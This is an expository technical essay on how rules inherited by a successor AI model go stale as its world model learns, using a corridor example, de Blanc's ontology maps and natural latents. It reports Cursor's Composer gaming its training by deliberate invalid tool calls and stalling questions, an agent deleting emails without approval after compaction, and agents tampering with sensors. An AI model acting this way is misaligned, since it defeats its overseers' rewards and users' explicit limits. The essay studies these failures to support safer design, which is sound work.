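# Keeping translated restrictions valid while a successor AI system goes on learning

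## What a translated restriction is and how later learning makes it stale

A translated restriction is a rule that an AI system takes over from an earlier system, reworded in the later system's concepts. The later system, or successor, may be a new version of a model trained by a developer, a replacement whose code and training data the earlier system helped to write, or the same system after so much learning that little remains of its old way of representing things. People who relied on the earlier system to leave a certain valve shut or a certain room empty will want the successor to do the same, but it may have no concept that closely matches "valve" or "room".

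A *world model* is what a system uses to predict its surroundings and the effects of its actions. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) describes a design common in robotics research. One encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for a possible action. From both lists, a predictor computes what the image's list will be a moment later. To plan, the system runs many action sequences through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

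An *ontology* is the set of concepts or states a world model uses to describe the world. (This is the computer scientists' sense of the word, which *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) distinguishes from the philosophers' sense, the study of what exists.) In a hand-built model, the ontology might be a short list of named places. In the design above, it is every list of numbers the encoder can produce, and most of those have no name in any human language.

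A *restriction* is a rule that forbids some outcomes or actions, stated in the concepts of some ontology. The *parent* is the system whose concepts the restriction first used, and the *successor* is the later system that must obey it. The *handoff* is when the successor receives the restriction. A *translation* restates the restriction in the successor's ontology as it stands at a given time.

A restriction has to be translated, not just copied across, for the same reason Pärnpuu gives for goals. A system can only evaluate what its model represents, so its goals have to use the model's own categories. When those categories change, the goal must be reworded to keep the same effect in the world.

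### The form c∘φ

O₀ is the set of states in the parent's ontology, and O₁ is the set in the successor's. The restriction is a function c on O₀, with c(s) = 1 if the rule forbids state s and c(s) = 0 if the rule permits it. For a rule about actions, c takes both a state and an action. The successor's model never produces a state from O₀, so c alone can't be applied to the states it does produce.

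A *translation map* φ takes each state of the newer ontology to a state of the older one. The translated restriction is c∘φ, which applies φ first and then c, so (c∘φ)(s) = c(φ(s)). The map has to run from new to old because c accepts only old states.

This form comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), where he used it for goals. His agent has a utility function U, which assigns each state of its ontology a number for how desirable that state is. When the agent adopts a new ontology, U∘φ carries the old preferences over. The mathematics is the same here, although his paper involves a single agent rather than a parent and a successor.

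Sometimes no single old state is the right counterpart of a new one, so De Blanc lets φ return a probability distribution over old states. φ is then a matrix with one row for each old state and one column for each new one. Multiplying the row of c's values by this matrix gives the probability that each new state corresponds to something forbidden. A goal can use these probabilities with little trouble, since an agent can value a state at one half. But a restriction must either forbid a state or allow it, so someone has to choose a threshold.

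### The corridor

An example adapted from de Blanc will serve throughout. A robot can move left or right along a corridor, and a move against an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor has three possible readings: left end, right end, and neither. The parent models the corridor as four squares in a row. The restriction forbids standing at the right end, so over the four squares c = (0, 0, 0, 1). The successor models the same corridor as five squares. (In de Blanc's original the right end is where the robot wants to be.)

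The sensor returns the same reading on every inner square, so two models can differ on the length, and only counting moves can show which is right. Starting from the left wall, the parent's model predicts the "right end" reading after three moves and the successor's predicts it after four.

De Blanc found a φ for this pair by searching numerically for the map under which each model best simulates the other. It matches the successor's end squares with the parent's end squares, and the successor's squares 2 and 4 with the parent's squares 2 and 3. The successor's middle square maps to the parent's squares 2 and 3 with a probability of about one half each. Composing φ with c gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the successor must keep off square 5, as intended. If the parent had forbidden its third square instead, the result would have been roughly (0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0), and whether the robot could use the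 middle of the corridor would have depended on the threshold.

Even this example has a second reading. The parent's square 4 was both "the right end" and "three moves from the left wall", but once there is a fifth square, those descriptions refer to different squares. This is a small case of a *split*, where one old concept has several reasonable continuations that conflict. De Blanc mentions the reading on which the robot should stop one square short of the end, but thinks it is a stretch.

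### What a later revision does

The map φ accepts states from O₁, the successor's ontology on one particular date. Suppose that some time after the handoff, the successor learns that one of its early moves carried it across two squares and that the corridor has six. It revises its model again, but nobody changes the rule.

| Square, counted from the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
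| Restriction in the parent's model | permits | permits | permits | forbids | | |
| Translation at handoff | permits | permits | permits | permits | forbids | |
| Same translation, six-square model | permits | permits | permits | permits | forbids | no value |
| Correct new translation | permits | permits | permits | permits | permits | forbids |

The translation was right when it was made, but it is now *stale*, meaning that it no longer matches the restriction because the world model has changed. It has no value for square 6 and the wrong value for square 5. What the robot does next depends on how its software treats a missing value. If the software treats it as permission, the robot may stand at the right end, which is the one thing the parent ruled out. If the software treats it as a prohibition, the right end stays closed, though more by luck than by design, and square 5 stays closed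 for no reason.

A missing value is easier to notice than a wrong one. Suppose the successor keeps its five squares but, after retraining, numbers them from the right. Then c∘φ still returns a value for every square, with no error message, but it now forbids the left end and permits the right.

Learned world models are closer to this second case. In one of the models that Wang and colleagues test, a state is a list of 384 numbers both before and after an update, so a rule written over such lists will always return a result. But if the update changed the encoder, the same camera image now yields a different list, while the rule still relies on what the numbers meant before the update.

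An update can also move a target that nobody has edited. In *GOALPOST*, Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied AdaJEPA, a method that adjusts the world model slightly after each stretch of movement to reduce its recent prediction errors. In their main test, a simulated task of pushing an object to a goal position, the adjustments raised the success rate from 34.1% to 59.6%. The adjustments included a single shift δ common to all the predicted outcomes, and adding only that shift to the unadjusted model recovered 94% of the gain. Because the planner uses only the difference between prediction and goal, shifting every prediction by δ has exactly the same effect as shifting the goal by −δ. Likewise, shifting every prediction effectively moves the boundary of a forbidden region in the space of states in the opposite direction.

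Their experiments concern goals, and the shift helped with those. The encoder stayed fixed and the shift brought predictions closer to what actually happened, so it would presumably have helped a restriction too. However, Zou and colleagues got a slightly larger gain, 29.9 points, with adjustments four times as strong, even though the model's predictions for the planner's candidate actions had become no more accurate. When they reversed the direction of the shift, success fell 10.7 points below that of the unadjusted model. So adjusting a model can change what the planner aims for without improving the model's predictions, and the new target may be better or worse than the old one.

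Stating a restriction in terms of sensor readings can keep it from going stale, but the agent may then satisfy it by tampering with the sensor. The corridor sensor has the same three readings under every model, so "never receive the reading *right end*" would survive the change from four squares to five to six. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) develops a version of this approach. The designer requires the model's predicted sensor readings to match the real ones, states the agent's objective in terms of those readings, and lets the rest of the model be nearly a black box. The same paper warns that an agent whose reward comes from a paperclip counter can earn a high reward by tampering with the counter. Likewise, the robot could cover its sensor and stand wherever it liked. De Blanc is unsatisfied with signal-based goals for much the same reason, since the signal is only a proxy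 for the external facts people care about.

### How present systems change after release

Systems already in use change often, and mostly without their users' involvement. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists what providers change, including the model's weights, through further training or compression, and the standing instructions, safety classifiers, document retrieval and routing that decides which model answers. All nine providers in the sample offer versioned model names, but only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently stands for. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a bias audit of language models over 13 months. Of four models from September 2025, providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route, while the fourth was still available under its old name but showed a significantly different pattern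 of bias. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding-tool company Cursor describe retraining a model on its users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews agents' notes and reorganises them between sessions. These changes affect a translation in different ways. New weights can alter the world model directly, new memories can alter what its predictions start from, and a routing change may swap in a different world model, whereas a new safety classifier can leave the model unchanged.

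### Four failures that are not staleness

At least four faults besides a stale translation can put a robot at the right end of the corridor, so its position alone is not evidence that the translation is stale. A new translation would not fix most of those other faults.

The translation may have been wrong from the start. If the translator had matched the parent's fourth square with the successor's fourth square only because the numbers agreed, the rule would have left the right end open on the first day. From outside, this looks like staleness, because the rule closes the wrong square in both cases. Telling an original error from a stale rule requires running the rule against a saved copy of the successor's model from the handoff. Facchini draws the same distinction for audits. A methodologically sound audit can still lapse, and Facchini uses "temporal validity" for the period over which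 its result stays true of the model behind a given name. A flawed audit has no such period. An error may also sit in a state that the successor's model already had at the handoff but the robot had never visited. However late it is found, it counts as an original error because no learning caused it.

In disobedience, by contrast, c∘φ correctly returns 1 for the right end and the robot's own model correctly places it there, but the robot goes anyway because something in its training rewarded going there. The nearest documented cases come from Cursor's retraining of its model, Composer. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky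 edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The parallel is loose, since neither case involved a stated restriction, but in both cases nothing was wrong with Composer's concepts and the remedy was to correct the reward.

Restrictions can also go missing. When an agent on a long task reaches the limit of the text it can hold at once, the software around it replaces the history with a summary, a step known as compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds "Don't act until I tell you to". The summary omits that sentence and recasts the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. When the user prompts the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions,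 compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than specifications of what to build. Keeping restrictions in a separate file outside the summary is a sensible way to prevent this loss, but it doesn't prevent staleness, because a rule can become stale without any change to its text.

The failure that is hardest to distinguish from staleness occurs when an unchanged model receives unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs was trained only on black cats and white dogs. It learns to tell them apart by colour, so it labels a white cat "dog", even though its concepts have not changed. Similarly, in the corridor, someone might leave a box in front of the right-hand wall, so that the sensor reads "neither" on square 5. The five-square model, φ and c are all still correct, but the robot identifies its position as square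 4.

It matters whether a system fails because of unfamiliar inputs or because of harmful revisions to its world model, since designers have to prevent the two differently. Against unfamiliar inputs, they can tidy up the environment or have the system notice when its inputs leave the range of its training. Against harmful revisions, they have to change the learning process itself. The distinction matters less once a system is in trouble, because the options are much the same (switch it off, slow it down, ask a supervisor) and a method that detects one problem will often detect the other. For translated restrictions, though, a further difference seems decisive. *Re-translation*, making a new translation after the world model has changed, repairs a stale rule but doesn't help with an unfamiliar input such as a box in front of a sensor.

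In practice, unfamiliar inputs and changes to the model can be hard to separate. When AdaJEPA encounters an object of a shape it has never seen, it predicts badly, which triggers an update, so the model has also changed by the next planning step. (It returns to its original weights at the start of each new episode.) It is also not always clear what counts as a change of ontology. In most neural networks, learning alters only the weights and leaves the set of features fixed, and with enough ingenuity one can describe any system that way by treating every change as a change in its probabilities. A more workable test is to give the old and new versions of the successor the same recorded sensor history and compare what c∘φ returns. If the verdicts differ, learning caused the difference, but the comparison does not show which verdict is right.

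## Making the translation at handoff so that it can last

A numerical search produced the map φ between the parent's four squares and the successor's five. Anyone who has to replace φ after the handoff will need the same inputs to that search, and some of them will be gone unless somebody kept them.

### Computing a map between two models

De Blanc works with finite-state models, whose states the agent never observes directly. At each time step, the model takes the agent's action, moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and produces a sensor reading with a probability that depends only on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probability of moving from any state to any other, and another matrix, A, holds the probability of each reading in each state. The corridor has two actions and three readings, so the parent's model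 consists of two 4 × 4 matrices and one 3 × 4 matrix, and the successor's consists of two 5 × 5 matrices and one 3 × 5 matrix.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic (the same machine with the states relabelled), φ should be that relabelling, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to a relabelling. This handles the successor that renumbers its squares from the right. The actions "left" and "right" keep their labels, so a newly computed φ would map each square's old number to its new one.

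Most pairs of models are not isomorphic, so de Blanc looks for the map that comes closest. He adds a second map that runs from old states to new ones and calls it φ⁻¹, although it is seldom a true inverse. He then asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Take a state of the successor's model, apply φ to get a distribution over the parent's states, let the parent's model predict the effect of an action, and bring the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should match what the successor's model predicts directly. In matrix terms, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ for every action x, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ. The sensor readings should match too, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀. (The formula de Blanc prints has an extra factor in each sensor term, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows his explanation in words.)

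His measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard way to express how badly one probability distribution, Q, stands in for another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/Q(i)), summed over the possible outcomes i.

The divergence is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. If Q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P, the divergence is infinite. De Blanc treats each column of a matrix as a distribution, with the model's own column as P and the simulated one as Q, and adds up the divergences over every column of every matrix. The best φ and φ⁻¹ are the pair with the smallest total.

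He used hill-climbing to find them. The program starts from random entries, makes small changes, and keeps those that lower the total, stopping when no small change helps. Different starting points led to different answers, so he ran it ten times and took the best. Each column of his φ gives the parent's counterpart of one of the successor's squares.

| φ | Successor's 1 | Successor's 2 | Successor's 3 | Successor's 4 | Successor's 5 |
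|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent's 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent's 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Parent's 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reverse map is less tidy.

| φ⁻¹ | Parent's 1 | Parent's 2 | Parent's 3 | Parent's 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor's 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Successor's 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| Successor's 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
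| Successor's 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| Successor's 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The parent's right end, square 4, maps cleanly to the successor's right end, square 5, because the sensor identifies it. In the parent's model only square 4 produces the reading "right end", so a φ that gave square 4 no share of square 5 would incur an infinite penalty.

The match is worse in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the robot stands on the successor's square 3 and moves right. The successor's model puts it on square 4 with certainty. The simulation starts from an even mixture of the parent's squares 2 and 3, moves that mixture one square to the right, and translates it back. This gives probabilities of 0.14 for square 3, 0.36 for square 4 and 0.50 for square 5, a mismatch of log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits, for that column alone. Some mismatch is unavoidable because the two models disagree about how many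 moves it takes to cross the corridor. It does no harm to a restriction on the right end, but it would carry over to a restriction on one of the inner squares.

### What the search cannot settle

De Blanc says his method is ad hoc, defined for only one class of ontologies, and intractable for large ones. The two maps in the corridor example have 40 entries in total, but for two models with a thousand states each, they would have two million. The robot world model described earlier, whose states are lists of 384 numbers, would have about 10¹¹⁵ states even if each number could take only two values, which is far too many for a matrix that anyone could write down. Any practical version would have to learn φ as a function from examples, and it would lose the exact comparison over all states that makes the corridor result easy to trust.

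The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay fixed, which excludes a lot of ordinary development. A language model that gains access to a new tool has, in de Blanc's terms, a new motor symbol, and the parent's model has no matrix for it. De Blanc leaves the replacement of sensors and motors as an open question, along with continuous models and time steps of different lengths.

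Hill-climbing also doesn't guarantee that the best of ten answers is the best possible one. A slightly worse map may do little harm when translating a goal. But when translating a restriction, two maps with nearly equal scores could disagree about whether a particular state is forbidden, and the small difference in score would then decide what the robot may do.

A deeper limit is that the criterion doesn't take into account the reason for the restriction. Suppose the parent's rule against square 4 exists because people come through a door in the right-hand wall. Then the successor should keep off square 5, as the computed map implies. Suppose instead that the robot trails a power cable that reaches only two moves from the left wall. In the parent's model that also forbids only square 4, so c is the same four numbers. In the successor's model the cable can't reach square 4 or square 5, but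 the computed translation leaves square 4 open. De Blanc's criterion can't produce a translation that forbids both squares. It would require the successor's square 4, where the sensor reads "neither", to correspond to the parent's square 4, where the sensor is certain to read "right end", and the penalty for that is infinite. So the search settles the ambiguity by matching sensor readings, whether or not they are relevant to the reason for the rule.

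A related difficulty arises with facts that the sensors don't reveal. Suppose a tank may hold water or acid, and the robot has no way to tell which. Both models have a state for water and a state for acid, and in each model the two states have identical transitions and readings. A map that matches water with acid gets exactly the same total as the correct one, so a rule against opening a tank of acid could be translated into a rule against opening a tank of water. More computing power wouldn't help, because the two models don't contain the information needed to pick the correct map.

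De Blanc also suggests a way to do all the translating in advance. The programmer could describe a family of possible ontologies, specify the goal in one of them, and have it automatically translated into all the others before switching the agent on. For the corridor, the family might be every corridor of between 2 and 100 squares. If the agent later discovered a sixth square, this would do no damage, because a translation for six squares would already exist. Where a designer can foresee how the successor's model may change, this is probably the best way to make a handoff last. But if the corridor turns out to have a side passage, the true layout is outside the family and has no translation. For a learned model, nobody can list the family in advance, and de Blanc notes that programmers may not understand an ontology that an agent has learned from experience.

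### Which concepts are guaranteed a translation

If nobody can list the successor's future ontologies, it would help to know which of the parent's concepts will survive in all of them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about this in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, here the parent and the successor, that each use *latent variables*, which are quantities that a model includes to explain its observations but that no sensor reports directly. The temperature of a gas is a latent variable in a model of how its molecules move.

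The theorem concerns two chosen pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, such as the readings of two instruments or the records of two different days. It assumes *agreement on observables*, which means that both models give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. The models can differ on everything else. Two properties of a latent variable then matter:

- *Mediation*: once the value of the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent accounts for everything the two have in common.
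- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to being one. Any moderately sized portion of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion provides almost no information about another portion some distance away.

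The corridor gives an exact example if there is a camera above the last square. Let X₁ be the robot's own sensor reading and X₂ be whether the camera sees the robot. "The robot is at the right end" is redundant, because either source is enough to determine it. It also mediates, because once its value is known, the camera adds no further information. "The robot is on the third square" is not redundant, because the robot's sensor gives the same reading on every inner square. De Blanc's search used a different method and produced a similar result, with clean matches at the ends and blurred ones in the middle.

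Wentworth and Lorell assume that the parent's latent and the successor's latent each mediate between X₁ and X₂. Under that assumption, the parent's latent is guaranteed to be a function of whichever mediating latent the successor uses if and only if the parent's latent is natural. Like φ, that function maps the newer concepts to the older ones.

The "if" half has a short proof in the exact case. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the successor's latent is fixed. By redundancy, one can compute the parent's concept from either X₁ or X₂ and always get the same answer. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant, because if either could take two different values, they would sometimes differ. So each value of the successor's latent determines the value of the parent's concept.

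For the "only if" half, suppose the successor's latent is X₁ itself. This counts as a mediator because, once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. A guarantee that covers every possible successor has to cover this one, so the parent's concept must be a function of X₁. The same argument with X₂ shows that the concept must also be a function of X₂, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

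The proof of the "if" half never uses mediation on the parent's side. Wentworth and Lorell state as a separate theorem that any mediating latent determines any redundant latent. This helps with restrictions, because a yes-or-no rule will rarely account for everything that two observations share. A rule is sure to have some translation if two separate sources each reveal whether the forbidden thing is happening, and the successor's concepts fully explain how those sources are related.

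Many concepts won't qualify. An exact natural latent exists only when X₁ and X₂ obey some strict constraint and are independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate. In one of their examples, some features of a system persist while the rest are thoroughly scrambled over time, so the persistent features are approximately a natural latent between an early state and a late one. This suggests that rules about lasting facts, such as which pipe carries gas, are safer to hand over than rules about temporary ones. The guarantee doesn't cover the contents of the tank, since no source reveals them.

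### How large an error the guarantee allows

When the conditions hold only approximately, Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by *entropy*, the average uncertainty in bits that remains about one quantity when another is known. An unseen fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If the mediation condition holds to within ε₁ bits and each redundancy condition to within ε₂ bits, then the successor's latent determines the parent's concept to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

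Their worked example has a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for flips scored 0 or 1 is just the side that came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If the parent's concept is "which side came up more often in the first batch" and the successor thinks in terms of the coin's bias, how well can the successor recover the parent's concept? The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once it is known. The redundancy condition holds only approximately, since the second batch does not always show the same majority as the first, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. Nearly all of this comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, where the majority is close to a toss-up. The bound is therefore 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.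 (Since the first batch determines its own majority exactly, a more careful count brings the bound down to 0.058.)

Whether 0.12 bits is a small error depends on how often the concept applies. An event that happens half the time has an entropy of one bit, so a bound of 0.12 means that the successor can nearly always tell whether it has happened. But an event that happens 1% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so a successor whose concepts contained no information about it would still satisfy the bound. Restrictions often concern rare events, and a restriction that works makes them rarer, so this problem seems to deserve more attention than the average error. The remedy is to choose data in which the forbidden state is common, such as recordings of trial runs near the right-hand wall, and calculate the error on that data.

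The guarantee also depends on how the data is divided. Wentworth and Lorell point out that treating each of 1,000 die rolls as a separate observable gives a poor bound, because the proven error grows with the number of observables. Two batches of 500 should do much better. Whoever prepares a handoff can therefore improve the guarantee without changing either model, by grouping the data into two large pieces that each reveal the concept clearly.

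### What further learning does to the guarantee

If the successor's further learning rearranges its concepts but leaves its predictions about X₁ and X₂ unchanged, the theorem still applies. The parent's concept is still a function of the successor's latent, but it may be a different function. For example, renumbering the squares from the right changes the function, so the old translation becomes stale even though "at the right end" remains a perfect natural latent. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent staleness, but it does identify concepts for which a correct new translation will exist.

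The theorem also doesn't supply that translation. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents, over which parts of the world. For a small model, de Blanc's search could find the translation. For a large one, a developer would more likely fit a function to examples with known right answers, and the theorem gives some reason to expect that a good fit exists.

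Learning that changes the successor's predictions about X₁ or X₂ takes it outside the theorem's assumptions. In the corridor example, the successor is already outside them at the handoff, so strictly the theorem does not cover even the simplest version. A robot that moves left or right at random spends equal time on every square in the long run, so the reading "right end" comes up a quarter of the time in the parent's model and a fifth of the time in the successor's.

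The "if" half requires less than full agreement, though. Its proof only needs the two sources to always give the same value for the parent's concept under the successor's own model. The four-square and five-square models meet this requirement because they differ on how often the robot is at the right end, but under both of them the sensor and the camera always match on whether it is there. One fixed rule reads "right end" from the sensor, and another reads it from the camera. After an update, a developer can use the updated model to calculate how much uncertainty the result of one rule leaves about the result of the other. If that figure is still close to zero, and the successor's concepts still explain how the two sources are related, then a translation exists however much else has changed.

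Checking that the models disagree only slightly overall is not a safe substitute for that measurement. Suppose the concept is a 1,000-bit serial number and, in the parent's model, two scanners always report it identically. After further training, in the successor's model, the scanners report unrelated numbers one time in a hundred. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new predictions from the old is only about 0.015 bits, but a successor that uses the second scanner's report as its latent is missing, on average, about 10 bits of what the first scanner shows. A yes-or-no concept can lose at most one bit, which is all the information it can hold.

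The developer uses the two sensors' readings only to find the right state in the successor's model, and the rule then applies to that state. Stating the rule in terms of the readings themselves would give the robot a reason to cover its sensor. But a robot that covers its sensor and walks to the wall still represents itself as being on square 5, because it has counted its moves. The method depends on accurate recordings, so the developer should collect them before the successor has any reason to interfere with them.

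*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) develops a version of the theorem for idealised reasoners that look for the shortest computer program that reproduces their data. This version doesn't require them to agree on predictions. Suppose a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those, and the bartender brings what the customer expected. If the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender by strength, the customer might have wanted a blue drink and got a pink one of the same strength. The proposed explanation for why they understand each other is that both have observed the same drinks and look for a summary that contains everything relevant to more than one drink and nothing specific to a single one. Any two such summaries are nearly equivalent, in the sense that a short program converts either into the other.

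This is attractive for a successor that keeps learning because old recordings stay the same while predictions change. A developer could keep a fixed archive of data and ask both systems to summarise it. However, the shortest program is uncomputable, so the result can only guide practical methods. The argument also requires both reasoners to measure program length on the same reference machine and to use only background knowledge they share. A successor that has learned a great deal since the handoff would have to set aside the background knowledge the parent lacked for the comparison to hold.

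### What to keep for the next translation

All this suggests what should go in a *source record*, the file that preserves the original restriction and whatever a later translator will need. A record for the corridor might look like this.

| Item | Entry for the corridor |
|---|---|
| Original restriction | "Do not stand at the right end"; c = (0, 0, 0, 1) over the parent's four squares |
| Parent's model | The matrices T₀ for "left" and "right", the matrix A₀, and software that runs them |
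| Translation map | φ and φ⁻¹, their total divergence, the runners-up, the threshold, and what happens when a state has no value |
| Labelled cases | Sensor and camera recordings, each marked "permitted" or "forbidden", with many from near the right-hand wall |
| Purpose | People come through a door in the right-hand wall |
| Test conditions | Empty corridor, original sensor, moves of one square, every square visited |

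The original restriction is worth keeping even once there is a working translation, because errors accumulate if each new translation starts from the last one. De Blanc's matrices show how quickly this can happen. Suppose the parent forbade its third square, and the successor moves to a model with five squares and later returns to one with four. If the translator forbids any state with at least a 25% probability of corresponding to a forbidden one, the first translation forbids squares 3 and 4 of the five. Translating that result back to four squares gives square 2 a probability of 0.27 and square 3 nearly 1, so the rule now forbids two squares where the parent forbade one. With a threshold of 75%, the first translation forbids only square 4, and the second gives square 3 a probability of 0.715, which is below the threshold, so the restriction disappears. Starting again from the original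 would have given exactly the parent's rule in both cases.

The record has to keep the parent's model because c is a list of values over that model's states and can't be interpreted without them. De Blanc's criterion also takes the parent's matrices as inputs, so nobody can compute a new φ without them. The record needs a copy of the model that still runs, rather than just a name and version number, because providers often retire models or change which model a name refers to.

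Keeping φ lets a later translator see the choices made at the handoff. Database engineers have a similar problem when they maintain mappings between databases whose structures change. Velegrakis, Miller and Popa observe in *Mapping Adaptation under Evolving Schemas* that such changes can leave mappings inconsistent, and that someone then has to detect and update them. In a later paper, they describe how their tool ToMAS records a user's choices among possible mappings and preserves them where it can. When several rewritings fit the new structure, the tool may rank them by how close they are in meaning to the existing mapping. Ranking by closeness is also a reasonable way to choose between translations of a restriction, provided the first φ was right. If it was wrong, this ranking preserves the mistake, which is one reason to include the next-best candidates in the record.

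A map that only pairs terms can also mislead. According to *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* (2022), which proposes a common format for mappings between scientific databases, published mappings often omit whether two terms are equivalent, merely related, or one broader than the other, and users make incorrect assumptions as a result. If the successor's concept is broader than the one the parent forbade, the translated rule will forbid some harmless things, and if it is narrower, the rule will miss some of what the parent forbade. A later translator who sees only the paired terms might mistake a deliberately broad match for an error and narrow it. SSSOM also has a place to record how each mapping was made, which makes it easier to reconcile mappings made by hand with those made by software.

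Labelled cases should be raw recordings with a verdict attached. A case stored as "parent's square 4" depends on the parent's ontology, but any later version of the successor can process a recording in its own way if its sensors are still compatible. If a developer plans to replace a sensor, it would be sensible to run the old and new ones side by side for a while and add those recordings to the file. The story of the bar suggests that a few cases may be enough where both systems already divide the world in the same way. Nobody knows in advance where that holds, so the collection should include many near misses and many forbidden states that seldom occur in normal operation.

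Of these items, only the purpose can settle the question of the door and the cable, since every recording made while the parent's model was in use might fit both explanations. The entry should therefore name the harm and how it happens, without relying on the parent's squares. For example, "Keep people at the door from being hit" still makes sense in a corridor of any length, while "keep off the last square" only repeats the rule.

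Test conditions are the easiest item to neglect. If φ worked in an empty corridor with one sensor, that shows only that it works under those conditions. The natural latents guarantee likewise holds only for two particular pieces of data and what the models predicted about them. If the record identifies those pieces of data and gives the measured redundancy error, a developer can repeat the measurement on an updated successor and see whether the old basis for the translation still holds. Without that entry, if the translation later failed, the developer couldn't tell whether learning had undermined it or it had never been tested in that situation.

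The file should be stored where the successor's learning cannot alter it. An agent that reorganises its notes between sessions might reword an old restriction in its current vocabulary, and the reworded text would then appear to be the original.

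## Sorting changes in the world model by what they do to the restriction

A developer who has kept a source record can compare each new version of the successor's model with the parent's. Many revisions leave a restriction intact or break it in a way that can be repaired by calculation. Others raise a question that can't be settled by calculation, such as which of two squares now counts as "the right end". The developer needs to know which kind of revision has occurred before deciding how to respond.

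### Armstrong's formalism

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, devised a formalism for describing such changes. He writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of *features*, such as pressure, colour or the number of a square. E is a set of *environments*, the combinations of feature values to which the model applies. Q is a probability distribution over E, which gives the likelihood of some facts given others. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, on AXRP, he gives the example of a gas whose features are pressure, temperature and volume, and whose probabilities are given by the ideal gas laws.

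Suppose further learning produces a new model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}. It is a refinement of M if a *projection* q maps some of the new environments (the set E₀*) to the old ones, covering every old environment. The new probabilities, translated into the old terms by q, must also be at least as good as the old ones by some standard of accuracy and simplicity. For example, a better gas model might add the molecules' own volume, which q would drop.

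Like φ, q runs from new to old. But de Blanc's φ has to assign something to every new state, whereas q can leave some new environments with no old counterpart. If R is a reward function on the old environments, Armstrong calls R* a *refactoring* of R when

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E₀*.

Substituting the restriction c for R gives c∘φ again. The equation fixes the verdict wherever q applies but allows any verdict elsewhere, which is where problems with restrictions arise.

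Armstrong's main example, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a collection of red cubes and blue eggs. The cubes ("rubes") are smooth and stay dark at night, while the eggs ("bleggs") have fur and glow. The old model includes only colour and texture, and predicts that red things are smooth. Armstrong's reward function counts the red objects. A restriction might instead forbid putting a red object into a furnace.

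Now the model gains two features, shape and glow. The furnace rule can become "no red objects", "no smooth objects", "no cubes", "no dark objects" or "nothing with at least two of those four features", and each version is a refactoring. The new model can describe a blue cube, but it gives blue cubes a probability of zero, so all these versions give the same result for every object that might turn up. Finer colour distinctions needn't cause a problem either. If some rubes are reddish purple and some bleggs are bluish purple, "red or reddish purple" still picks out the rubes.

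Then a red, dark cube with fur turns up. The rule "no red objects" keeps it out of the furnace, but "no smooth objects" lets it in. Armstrong imagines environments with about a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, so whether the odd object counts as a rube changes a rube-counting reward by only one part in a billion. A restriction, however, must either permit or forbid that object, so a tolerance that suits a goal can be much too loose for a restriction.

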